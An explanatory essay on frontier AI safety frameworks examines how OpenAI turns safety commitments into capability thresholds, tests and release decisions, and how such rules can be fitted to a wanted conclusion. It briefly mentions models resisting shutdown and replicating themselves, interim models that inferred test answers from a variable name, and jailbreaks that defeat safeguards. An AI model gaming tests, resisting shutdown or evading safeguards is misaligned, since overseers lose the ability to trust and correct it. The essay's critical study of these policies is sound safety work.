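# How AI developers turn safety commitments into capability thresholds and release rules

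## How a safety framework turns a principle into a release decision

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the dangerous abilities it will test its models for, and says which safeguards it will put in place, or when it will hold a model back, if a model has them. These policies cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models, and most deal only with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. Each is based on a principle almost anyone would accept, that developers should not release a model that could cause a catastrophe. Before that principle can be applied to an actual model, someone has to decide what counts as a catastrophe,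 how to tell that a model could cause one, and how much protection is enough.

METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed with a trial version on 18 December, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks as of December 2025, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, at one point listed six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

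The twelve documents differ a good deal. By METR's count, nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the best of the twelve a score of only 34% on criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Five leading developers have since published or updated fuller versions, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still faults them for sometimes failing to set numerical thresholds or make clear who has the authority to decide.

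### From a promise to a threat model

OpenAI has published both its rules and detailed accounts of applying them, so its biology category is a good one to follow from end to end. The rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, from April 2025. The application is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which the company published with its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. (A rewrite of the rules is under way, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August, but the September card still uses the biology thresholds described here.)

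OpenAI's principle is that it will not deploy highly capable models until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A footnote describes such harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Britain's National Risk Register sets a lower threshold, classing an event as catastrophic at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, puts the economic scale that frameworks address at tens of billions of dollars. A cyberattack that killed nobody and did $50 billion of damage would meet that threshold but not OpenAI's. OpenAI deals with smaller harms through other safety measures.

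OpenAI puts a danger on its main list only if it meets five conditions. The harm must be large, there must be a plausible path to it from the AI capability, and a test must track the danger closely. The harm must also be one that people could not already cause with older tools (OpenAI gives 2021 as an example date), and it must either happen at once or be impossible to remedy. In 2025, OpenAI judged that three areas qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A danger that nobody can yet measure stays off the main list however bad it would be, although OpenAI keeps a second list of areas for further research.

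The next step is the threat model, a description of how a capability could lead to a particular harm, and through whom. The Frontier Model Forum recommends working both backward from a disaster to what an attacker would need and forward from a model's abilities to how someone might abuse them. OpenAI's main biology scenario is a novice trying to make a known pathogen. OpenAI assumes that one of the main obstacles is laboratory work, especially the tacit knowledge and troubleshooting that people learn at the bench and seldom write down. If novices mostly failed for another reason, such as being unable to get the materials, tests of bench knowledge would be poor evidence about the danger. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, approves the threat models, including assumptions like this one.

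### Why developers chose capability thresholds

The developer now needs a tripwire. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the candidates.

The simplest kind is a compute threshold, a limit on the computation used to train a model. Anyone with the training records can check it, and so far models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, and a very large model may be harmless. The Forum would use compute only as a first filter.

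A risk threshold is the most direct kind of threshold because it limits the estimated probability and size of the harm itself, much as aviation regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Those regulators have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail, but AI developers have no comparable record for AI-assisted pandemics. A risk threshold would also require somebody to say openly what chance of mass death is acceptable, and the Forum thinks that discussion should include people besides the developers.

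A capability threshold sits between the two. It describes something a model can do that would be dangerous without safeguards, and a developer can test for it before release without knowing how many would-be attackers exist or how often they would succeed. Meta uses a related approach, listing intolerable outcomes and assessing whether a model would uniquely enable them. The Forum calls capability thresholds an effective compromise. Although it is describing its own members' practice, its argument that developers lack data on attackers is strong.

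One drawback of this compromise, the Forum concedes, is that capability alone doesn't account for how people will use a system after release. The same biological skill is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download and modify than in one available only through a monitored service. A threshold is also a single cutoff, while danger presumably rises gradually. And a developer can follow the procedure up to this point without stating what probability of catastrophe it would accept, though it has to face that question later, when it judges its safeguards.

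OpenAI sets two thresholds in biology. A model is High if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning people with a basic relevant technical background, in creating known biological or chemical threats. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention once it has the right equipment. Both need safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI's rule is to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified those additional safeguards.

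"Counterfactual" refers to uplift, or how much better people do a task with the model than with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT. A fixed baseline like this prevents what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", in which each new model adds only a little risk to the one before and the small additions accumulate. Microsoft, by contrast, compares its models with what is currently available. The Forum worries that fixed baselines could handicap a careful developer while less careful ones press ahead. OpenAI leaves itself room to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the competitor.

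### An invented example: one trial, two verdicts

OpenAI does not quantify "meaningful", and Anthropic did not quantify "significantly help", its wording for a similar threshold in the version of its framework that METR compared. Quantifying these terms would help but would not be enough.

In a hypothetical trial, 25% of novices complete a laboratory task with 2021 tools and 50% complete it with a model's help. The model is below a cut-off of three times the baseline, because the success rate only doubled, but above a cut-off of a 20-percentage-point rise, because the rate rose by 25 points. If the developer compares odds instead of percentages, the odds of success exactly tripled, from 1:3 to 1:1, which puts the model right at the first cut-off.

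The result also depends on how much of the attack the trial covers. Suppose an attack takes five such steps, all independent and with the same success rates. The chance of completing all five rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 32. This reverses both verdicts, because the model now easily exceeds the ratio cut-off, with a factor of 32, but falls short of the percentage-point cut-off, with a rise of 3 points.

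A developer can reasonably measure the rise in success rate in percentage points or as a ratio. The rise in percentage points, multiplied by the number of people who try, gives the number of extra successes. The ratio shows how much the danger grows relative to its existing level, though no model can triple a success rate that starts above one third. A developer that chooses between the measures after seeing the results is also choosing whether the model passes.

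### Testing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, and uses slower work, such as laboratory studies, to check those tests. The automated tests do not measure uplift directly. For each one, OpenAI sets in advance an indicative score that it will treat as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold.

The test result depends on elicitation, which is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability. OpenAI commits to testing at the highest settings, with the best available supporting software, and on a version of the model that rarely refuses for safety reasons. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since users may later find better techniques.

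OpenAI ran four automated tests on Astra for the High threshold in biology. For three of them, it set the indicative score at roughly the 80th percentile of human experts.

| Test | Basis of the indicative score | Indicative score | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab protocols, 108 questions | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
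| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols, 156 questions | 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

In the tacit-knowledge row, the verdict depends on how refusals are scored. Astra's plain score is well below the indicative score, and its adjusted score is well above it. On 60 questions, the percentages work out to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. OpenAI counts the refusals as successes because it trained the model to refuse such questions, so a refusal is no evidence that the model lacks the answer. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, excludes refused questions when it scores its own tests. That method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the indicative score. OpenAI's adjustment is the stricter of the two. It compensates for testing a model that refused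 many questions, whereas the framework refers to a version that rarely refuses.

The scores go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study. No published rule sets how many of the four tests a model must pass, and OpenAI describes the decision as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. Astra passed three tests, but OpenAI suspects that two of them have become too easy to distinguish between strong models, and it may retire them. Astra would then have one pass and one fail. All four tests compare a model's answers with those of experts, but the threshold concerns what novices could achieve, and only the threat model connects the two.

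OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution and said that further laboratory studies might change that rating. It had done the same in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card, applying the High safeguards while acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence" of meaningful help to novices. It repeated the step in OpenAI's *GPT-5*, and its GPT-6.2 models carried the same rating in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI has therefore not waited for proof that a model is over the High threshold in biology, which is more cautious than its written rule. This caution probably takes less work with each release, since the company can reuse most of its safeguards.

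The Critical threshold is less firmly established. OpenAI again used four tests, such as predicting which variants of a virus shell will assemble properly, and Astra fell short on all of them (0.528 against an indicative score of 0.600 on that one). OpenAI calls the indicative scores preliminary and says they were difficult to set for the three new tests, for which it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The new tests replaced two older ones in the same card that reported the verdict. That timing may raise suspicion, but OpenAI says it had been working on the replacements before it began testing Astra. It also had a good reason to drop one of the old tests, because some interim versions of the model had worked out how many correct answers each question had from the name of a variable in the test software. OpenAI published Astra's results on both old tests, and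 the change did not affect the verdict, since the model scored 0% against an indicative score of 30% on one and 11% against 90% on the other.

### Safeguards and the decision to release

Once a model counts as High, the responsible staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the severe harm could happen, matches each to a safeguard, gives evidence that the safeguards work, and estimates the risk that remains with them in place. For biology, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and passes them to a second model, which can block the answer. OpenAI bans abusive users and gives vetted life-science organisations somewhat freer access.

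These safeguards miss some requests they should block. When SecureBio tested a safeguarded version of Astra, the model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones. Not every answer to the remaining 17% would be dangerous. OpenAI's main defence, though, is that an attacker would probably need tailored help many times, so refusals, blocks and bans would together be a serious obstacle even if the model gave some harmful answers. That is plausible, but it too is a hypothesis from the threat model.

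Outside testing can change what OpenAI ships. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the successor model that rarely refused requests for help in evading screening when the separate classifiers were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request, before the release on 17 November. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix strengthened one of several layers of protection.

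The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a question that capability thresholds allowed OpenAI to put off. OpenAI has not published a maximum probability of severe harm, or a leakage rate above which it would refuse to release a model. Outsiders can check that 63% is more than 31%, but they have no comparable figures for checking whether the safeguards are sufficient. They also see only a summary of the Safeguards Report, because the full version contains details that would help attackers.

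The group makes a recommendation, but the decision belongs to Leadership, which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership may accept any remaining risk and may decide without the group's participation. It also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. A committee of the board of directors can review Leadership's decision, and the board itself can reverse it. With Astra, the group made its recommendation and Leadership found the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. Leadership also decides on proposed changes to the framework after the group makes a recommendation.

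## When specifying a principle becomes fitting it to a conclusion

Before OpenAI could apply its promise about dangerous models to GPT-6 Astra, it had to decide who counts as a novice, how much help is meaningful and which tests to trust. Philosophers call this specification, which means adding detail to a general principle until people can use it to decide a case. This step is unavoidable, but whoever adds the detail can also steer the decision. A rule is fitted when someone chooses its details to permit a decision that was already wanted.

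### Richardson's account of specifying norms

The philosopher Henry Richardson set out the idea in *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990) as a better way to handle clashes between moral principles. Deducing the answer from a principle seldom works, because the principle is too vague. Balancing, or judging which principle matters more in the case at hand, leaves too much to intuition in his view. Richardson proposed making the principles more detailed until they no longer clash.

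*Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (Furlan, 2024) explains that a more detailed norm must meet three conditions to count as a specification. The new norm must add real content, such as who should act, when, and by what means. The added content must be relevant to the original norm. And anything that satisfies the new norm must also satisfy the original, if we read both as having no exceptions. Richardson calls this last condition extensional narrowing.

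A specification can easily fail to serve the principle it came from. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (DeMarco and Ford, 2006) discusses an example from the dominant medical ethics textbook, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. The textbook gives "follow a patient's advance directive" as a specification of respect for autonomy. An advance directive is a patient's written instructions for care in case they later can't decide. But patients sometimes change their minds without updating the document, and a doctor who then follows it is not respecting their autonomy. Richardson replied that it takes a fairly complex argument to get from respecting autonomy to following directives.

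Rules in safety frameworks often have the same gap. How well a rule works depends on the threat model behind it, so a developer could hold back every model that scores above 31% on a virology test and still release a dangerous one if the test misses the danger.

Even a norm that meets all three conditions may be a bad one. Richardson justifies a norm by its coherence with a person's other commitments. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Reasoning*, describes people who "prune and adjust" their commitments until these support one another. This is John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people revise general principles to fit their firmest judgments about cases, and revise judgments to fit principles, without treating either as final.

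### The objection that too many specifications fit

Richardson's own example is a severely malformed newborn whose parents ask the doctors to withhold food and fluids. Respecting the parents' choice conflicts with the norm against killing and the duty to benefit patients. He resolved this partly by specifying that doctors should respect parents' reasonable choices "so long as they respect the children's rights".

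Carson Strong, a bioethicist who prefers to compare hard cases with settled ones, tested Richardson's norms on a case with more medical detail. A baby girl has trisomy 18, a chromosomal disorder, along with serious heart defects and an oesophagus that does not reach her stomach. She has a 10% chance of surviving her first year, and would have severe mental deficits if she did. Her parents want neither surgery nor continued feeding. DeMarco and Ford report that Strong found the norms did not settle the matter, partly because it is unclear what rights the girl has, including whether she has a right to the surgery.

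Someone has to specify what a child's rights include. One doctor might write that they include any operation that gives her a chance to live, and another that they exclude operations that would probably only prolong her dying. Both versions add relevant detail and fit a recognisable moral outlook, the first centred on the value of life and the second on sparing suffering. But they give opposite answers for this girl, and a doctor who already wants to honour the parents' wishes can see at once which to adopt.

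Furlan argues that a principle can be specified in many ways, so there must be some method for comparing the results, and he thinks the defenders of specification have not fully provided one. Arras (2017), in *Methods in Bioethics*, doubts that specification escapes the problems of balancing, since people who add a qualifying clause because a competing value bothers them still have to decide how much that value matters. Beauchamp and Childress, who adopted Richardson's method, caution that a specification "may be arbitrary" or "lack impartiality".

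Defenders of specification have several replies. Beauchamp and Childress accept that the same principles can yield contradictory specifications, and they expect the search for coherence to eliminate some of them. If more than one survives, Arras suggests, they can answer with Aristotle that practical reasoning cannot be more exact. Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms*, adds that a judgment is not arbitrary as long as it stays within what the principles demand. Another complaint is that coherence does not determine which principles to choose. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* replies that this assumes the choice could be settled without relying on judgment. Strong's alternative, comparing cases, may be no better off. *Specification and other methods for determining morally relevant facts* argues that it works much like specification, and that applied ethics needs some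 such method.

These replies work as a general defence of specification, since a choice isn't arbitrary just because a rival version exists. They are less reassuring when a company is judging its own product. Richardson allows people to revise any of their commitments, so a developer that controls its threat model, tests and thresholds can adjust all three until they support the release it wants. The resulting framework could still be fully coherent. Coherence would constrain the developer much more if it could not change some of these parts, or could not change them in time for the release decision.

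Richardson and his critics agree that people should be able to see the reasons behind a decision. He complains that balancing "tends to mask the real reasons at work". DeMarco and Ford make nearly the same complaint about specified rules, because the finished rule does not include the argument that produced it. On either view, a developer that publishes a threshold without the reasoning for it omits the part most worth checking.

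### How honest choices produce a wanted result

Fitting a rule to a conclusion does not require dishonesty. The best evidence comes from psychology. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) set out to show, using real data and legitimate statistics, that listening to a song can make people younger, which is impossible. It reported that students who listened to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, going by their birth dates, than students who listened to an instrumental track. The result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time.

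They then revealed what they had left out. They had tested 34 students but reported on only 20, dropping everyone who heard a third song. They had checked the results after roughly every ten students, without deciding in advance when to stop. They had also asked roughly ten other questions and chosen to adjust for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the difference was smaller and no longer significant.

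To measure how much such choices matter, Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 studies for each of several situations, using random data with no real effect. Without such choices, 5% of the studies should still have found an effect.

| What the researcher may choose after seeing the data | Studies that find a false effect |
|---|---|
| Which of two related measures to report, or their average | 9.5% |
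| Whether to add 10 participants to each group | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% |
| Which of three groups to compare | 12.6% |
| The first two choices together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

Simmons and colleagues attribute this to researchers wanting a particular result while facing choices with no clear right answer, rather than to malice. People are good at finding justifications for what they want. In about 30 articles, many of the researchers excluded responses for being too fast, but some set the cut-off at 100 milliseconds and others at 150, 200 or 300. None of these cut-offs is clearly wrong, so a researcher can defend whichever one makes the result significant.

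The same thing can happen with capability tests. Suppose that a model really is above a dangerous threshold, and that each test has a probability *a* of wrongly clearing it. If the developer runs *k* independent tests, the probability that every test gets it right is (1 − *a*)^*k*. The probability that at least one wrongly clears the model is therefore

1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*.

If each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model, the chance that at least one of ten tests does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With four tests, the number OpenAI ran for its High threshold in biology, the chance is 18.5%, and with fourteen it is just over half. A developer that looks at ten results and then sincerely concludes that the one clearing the model came from the most realistic test has raised its risk of error from 5% to about 40%.

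Real tests of one model are not independent, so 40% is too high for most actual sets of ten. If all ten always agreed, the risk would stay at 5%. The three analyses in the top row of the table would give a false-positive rate of 14.3% if they were independent, but the rate is only 9.5% because the measures are related. But a few ordinary choices can together give a researcher a lot of freedom. By the formula, it would take about eighteen independent tests to reach a rate of 60.7%.

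Developers can't solve this problem simply by treating any one alarming result as decisive, because that would flag too many harmless models. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, about 40% of harmless models will set off at least one alarm. That is a fair argument for weighing the results together, as OpenAI does, but a developer can still say before testing how it will weigh them. More data won't always help either. A larger trial would estimate more precisely how much a model helps novices, but the developer would still have to choose whether to measure that help in percentage points or as a ratio.

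Showing that a developer had room to fit a rule to a conclusion does not show that it did. In psychology, many later articles cited the 2011 paper to suggest that false findings were common, according to Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022). The 2011 simulations can't show that, because they don't measure how many researchers used the flexibility they had, or how often.

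### Three innocent changes that look like fitting

A developer that changes a rule shortly before a release may have learned something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes making a principle more specific as one of the ways people learn from new and difficult cases. If a laboratory trial showed that novices fail mostly because they can't get the materials, a developer would have good reason to rewrite a threat model that assumes they fail at the lab work. Simmons and colleagues accept exploring data for ideas if researchers label it as exploration or repeat the same analysis on new data. A developer can do the equivalent by applying a lesson from one model starting with the next. That delay would defeat the purpose of a rule fitted to a conclusion, because such a rule has to cover the model that prompted it.

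Correcting an error usually can't wait either. OpenAI would have been silly to keep relying on the biology test that revealed the number of correct answers in a variable name. But people look hardest for faults in tests whose results they dislike. If several of a developer's tests have flaws and its staff closely examine only the ones that would block a release, the overall verdict will lean towards release even if every correction is justified. Publishing the results both ways, as OpenAI did when it replaced two biology tests, lets readers see whether the correction mattered.

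Treating a model as dangerous as a precaution, as OpenAI has done in biology, also departs from the written rule. This normally burdens the developer, so it would be an odd way to reach a decision the developer already wanted. But a company that already has the safeguards may find it cheaper to treat each new model as dangerous than to run the trials that would rule the danger out, and it can release the model either way.

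### Four questions for the cases

Outsiders can't observe why a company chose a rule, but they can ask about things that leave a record. Four questions are useful, but one bad answer doesn't prove that the company fitted the rule to a conclusion. A critic who needs only one bad answer has four chances to find it, just as a researcher with four analyses to choose from has four chances to get the result they want.

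It matters whether a developer fixed its criterion before it knew the result. A developer that commits to one test in advance keeps its risk of wrongly clearing a model at 5%, however many other tests it runs. Simmons and colleagues ask researchers to decide when they will stop collecting data before they start, and care less about which rule they choose. Clinical trial registration has a similar purpose. A dated, public document is good evidence that the criterion came first, but it can't show that the criterion was strict enough. Developers rarely choose a criterion without some idea of the result, since they know how their previous models scored and often test early versions of the new one. A criterion that was changed late may also be correct, as in the case of the variable-name error.

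It also helps to ask whether the stated reason for a change would hold if no model were near the threshold. This question is based on Richardson's relevance condition, which says that added detail should serve the purpose of the original norm. For example, leaked answers make a test unreliable whatever the latest model scored on it, but a threshold isn't wrong just because it would delay a launch. A good reason may still not be the company's real one, since the company might know about a flaw for a year and fix it only when the fix becomes useful. However, a change made as a model nears a threshold is not necessarily self-serving, because that is when staff naturally study the threshold most closely.

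If a rule has led the developer to delay a release, withhold a feature or spend heavily on security, it did more than describe what the company would have done anyway. I expect outsiders to find such cases the most persuasive evidence, but their absence is hard to interpret. Perhaps no model has been dangerous enough yet, or the developer built its safeguards early, which a good rule should encourage. An apparent case may also have another cause, since a company can delay a product for commercial reasons and credit its safety policy. And a rule that does constrain the developer can still guard against the wrong danger.

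The final test is whether an outsider applying the text would reach the same verdict. If someone with no stake in the release reads the rule and the test results and reaches a different one, the developer must have relied on something outside the text. That may be ordinary judgment. Furlan cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that language always leaves rules somewhat open, so two honest readers can disagree about a hard case. Outsiders also see less of the evidence than the company does. Agreement doesn't prove that a rule wasn't fitted to its conclusion, since every reader would apply a rule that exempted one model by name in the same way.

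## OpenAI's 2025 revision of which risks count

OpenAI first rewrote its safety framework in April 2025, just before it released its o3 model. The original *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each danger from a model as low, medium, high or critical, once before safeguards and once after. OpenAI could release a model only if its scores after safeguards were all medium or below. Version 2 has only two levels, High and Critical, which describe what a model can do regardless of its safeguards. OpenAI can therefore release a model rated High if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

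| Clause | December 2023 | April 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main list of dangers | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; persuasion; model autonomy | Cyber; biological and chemical; AI self-improvement | Looser |
| High level in biology | Helps an expert develop a new threat, or someone with basic training make any threat | Helps someone with basic training make a known threat, compared with 2021 tools | Mixed |
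| Critical level in cyber | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Does so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Tighter |
| Critical level in AI research | Does AI research fully autonomously | Is a superhuman research scientist, or makes progress five times as fast for several months | Looser |
| Dangers nobody has identified yet | A standing process to look for them | No separate process | Looser |
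| Models used only inside OpenAI | Tests during training | Also names major internal agents as covered | Tighter |
| Outside audits | Independent auditors will check the test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | Looser |
| Safety drills | At least once a year, as a recommendation | Continuous adversarial testing instead | Looser |

Version 2's list of changes omits the audits and the search for unidentified dangers. In a long critique, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz (2025), a writer who follows AI closely, warns readers not to rely on the list.

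The revision's wording only partly supports Mowshowitz's view that it strengthened the biology thresholds. In 2023, OpenAI rated a model High if it helped an expert create even a weak new threat, because OpenAI saw this as an early sign of worse to come. Now a new threat has to be "highly dangerous" to count, and it counts only towards Critical. Helping a complete beginner make a known weapon used to be Critical, but no longer is. The fixed 2021 baseline does make the rule stricter, because it prevents risk from creeping up.

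The 2025 revision made the cyber threshold easier to meet. A model now has to find flaws in "many" critical systems, rather than in all software, which almost no model could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company placed at Critical, in terms that closely follow the 2025 wording.

The threshold for AI research rose substantially. The 2023 text gave the example of a model that independently finds and confirms a way to double computing efficiency. Under version 2, one way to reach Critical is to produce a new generation of models in about four weeks and sustain that pace for several months. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have advanced at least three generations before it could confirm this. The other route, a superhuman research agent, is meant to give earlier warning, but he considers that threshold too high as well.

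### From "medium" to "sufficiently minimize"

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously ruled out anything above medium. This makes the change sound bigger than it was, because the old limit applied only after safeguards were added. Under both versions, OpenAI responds to a High model by adding safeguards and releasing it. Mowshowitz calls the revision "a rather large retreat" but concedes that the new release rule is "not a functional change".

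OpenAI did change how it decides that the safeguards have worked. Under the 2023 method, it would rerun the capability tests on the safeguarded model and see whether the model's level had fallen. Suppose a model answers 60% of dangerous biology questions, and after training it refuses nearly all of them and scores 2%. It would pass, even if a user with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around refusals) could still obtain most of the original answers. The 2023 text did commit OpenAI to testing the "worst known case", so a diligent tester might have tried jailbreaks too. But in version 2 OpenAI calls the old approach flawed, and Stein-Perlman (2025), otherwise a severe critic, agrees in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

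Under the new method, OpenAI must make at least one of three claims about each plausible route to misuse: that users won't get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Staff choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and set a minimum it must reach. They might measure how quickly the company fixes a newly discovered jailbreak, or how many accounts a tester can open without detection. These measurements show how protection works or fails much better than running the same test again.

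However, the old rule described how far safeguards had to reduce a risk. "Medium" in biology meant that a model could help existing experts create a known threat, but could not enable someone with an introductory biology course to do so. An outsider could use this definition to argue that a safeguarded model was still too dangerous. The new framework has no comparable description of when a risk is "sufficiently minimized". Stein-Perlman objects that this would be the right standard for any dangerous capability, so readers learn nothing from it about the High level in particular. The framework gives examples of safeguards but doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that they work. He also finds the High threshold for biology vague, since it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

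OpenAI had a fair excuse for not setting a numerical standard in April 2025. By its own assessment, none of its models was yet capable enough to pose severe risks even without safeguards, so any number would have been partly a guess. That excuse has weakened with each High model it has released since. Its reason for dropping the lower levels is less convincing. It says that "low" and "medium" were not "operationally involved" in its work, but its own release rule set medium as the ceiling. Mowshowitz also misses the lower levels because they let outsiders follow a model's progress towards danger.

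### What the five criteria admit and exclude

Version 2 introduced the five conditions for putting a danger on the main list, and OpenAI says Meta's framework partly inspired them. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. An old kind of harm can still be net new if frontier AI makes it possible at a new scale, at a lower cost or for new attackers.

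A novice making a known pathogen fits all five criteria reasonably well. The risk is new because the novice could not make the pathogen before.

The 2023 framework rated a model High for persuasion if its content was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Version 2 removed the category and did not list persuasion as a subject for research either. OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit its criteria but doesn't say which criterion it fails.

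It probably passes two of them. There is a plausible path from mass persuasion to serious harm, and near-free propaganda written for each reader is new in cost and scale. It is less clear whether persuasion is measurable. OpenAI had been measuring it, and according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, its recent models had reached medium. Medium meant being as persuasive as an ordinary op-ed or conversation, which a laboratory study can test, but it is hard to see how anyone would test a model's effect on a whole country before release. An independent safety researcher, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, defended the removal partly on these grounds.

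OpenAI's explanation refers to its definition of severe harm, which suggests that severity was the main reason for dropping persuasion. A stolen election might kill nobody and cause no economic damage measurable in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion could be gravely dangerous to children or to people living under authoritarian governments, and most such harms would also fall outside the definition. But OpenAI counted persuasion in 2023 under a similar definition, which covered hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the "severe harm or death of many individuals". The new wording is somewhat narrower, but it doesn't explain why a model that can persuade almost anyone to do anything would be unable to cause thousands of deaths.

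Mowshowitz looked for a technical reason for the change and found only the last criterion. He accepts that a society needs less advance protection from harms it can notice and repair. But he objects that persuasion can prevent the repair, because people who have been persuaded will not want to undo what happened. His argument is strong for the old Critical level but weaker for ordinary propaganda, which opponents and journalists can still answer.

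OpenAI defends the removal by arguing that other measures suit persuasion better. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and the company's published rules for how models should behave. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI". Stein-Perlman also thinks the removal was right, although he is somewhat worried about manipulation by the models themselves. Persuasive ability also has good uses, and Goldman and Kahn mention research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

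Those measures mostly act after release. A ban on campaigning can stop a known customer from running an influence operation, but it gives OpenAI no reason to hold back a model that is far more persuasive than the last. OpenAI returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to comply with Californian and European rules. The document lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk but gives it no risk tiers, though the other categories have them. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and still prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. The document defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. That dollar figure is over a hundred times lower than the 2025 revision's, but OpenAI still has no threshold for persuasion.

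Nuclear weapons show a different weakness in the criteria. A nuclear explosion would clearly be severe and immediate, but OpenAI moved the category to its research list because much of the relevant knowledge is secret and it can't fully study the danger outside a classified setting. It also says that fissile material and specialised equipment are major obstacles for any attacker. Secrecy makes the danger harder for OpenAI to assess but, unlike those obstacles, doesn't make it less likely. Mowshowitz accepts the change because he thinks biology matters far more. OpenAI says it will consult the US government and strengthen safeguards if a model shows the ability.

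Mowshowitz objects to the demotion of autonomous replication, in which a model survives, copies itself, acquires resources and resists shutdown. In the 2023 version, a model that could survive and replicate profitably with minimal instruction was rated Critical. In version 2, OpenAI says the threat models are not yet mature enough for the main list. Mowshowitz replies that a new benchmark, RepliBench, had just shown models getting close, which suggests that the ability could be measured. OpenAI plans to move replication back to the main list if the danger grows, but does not specify what level of ability would require this. Mowshowitz would set thresholds for such dangers even without a good test, judge them qualitatively, and treat a suspected High model as High. This proposal is workable, since OpenAI has since taken much the same precaution in biology.

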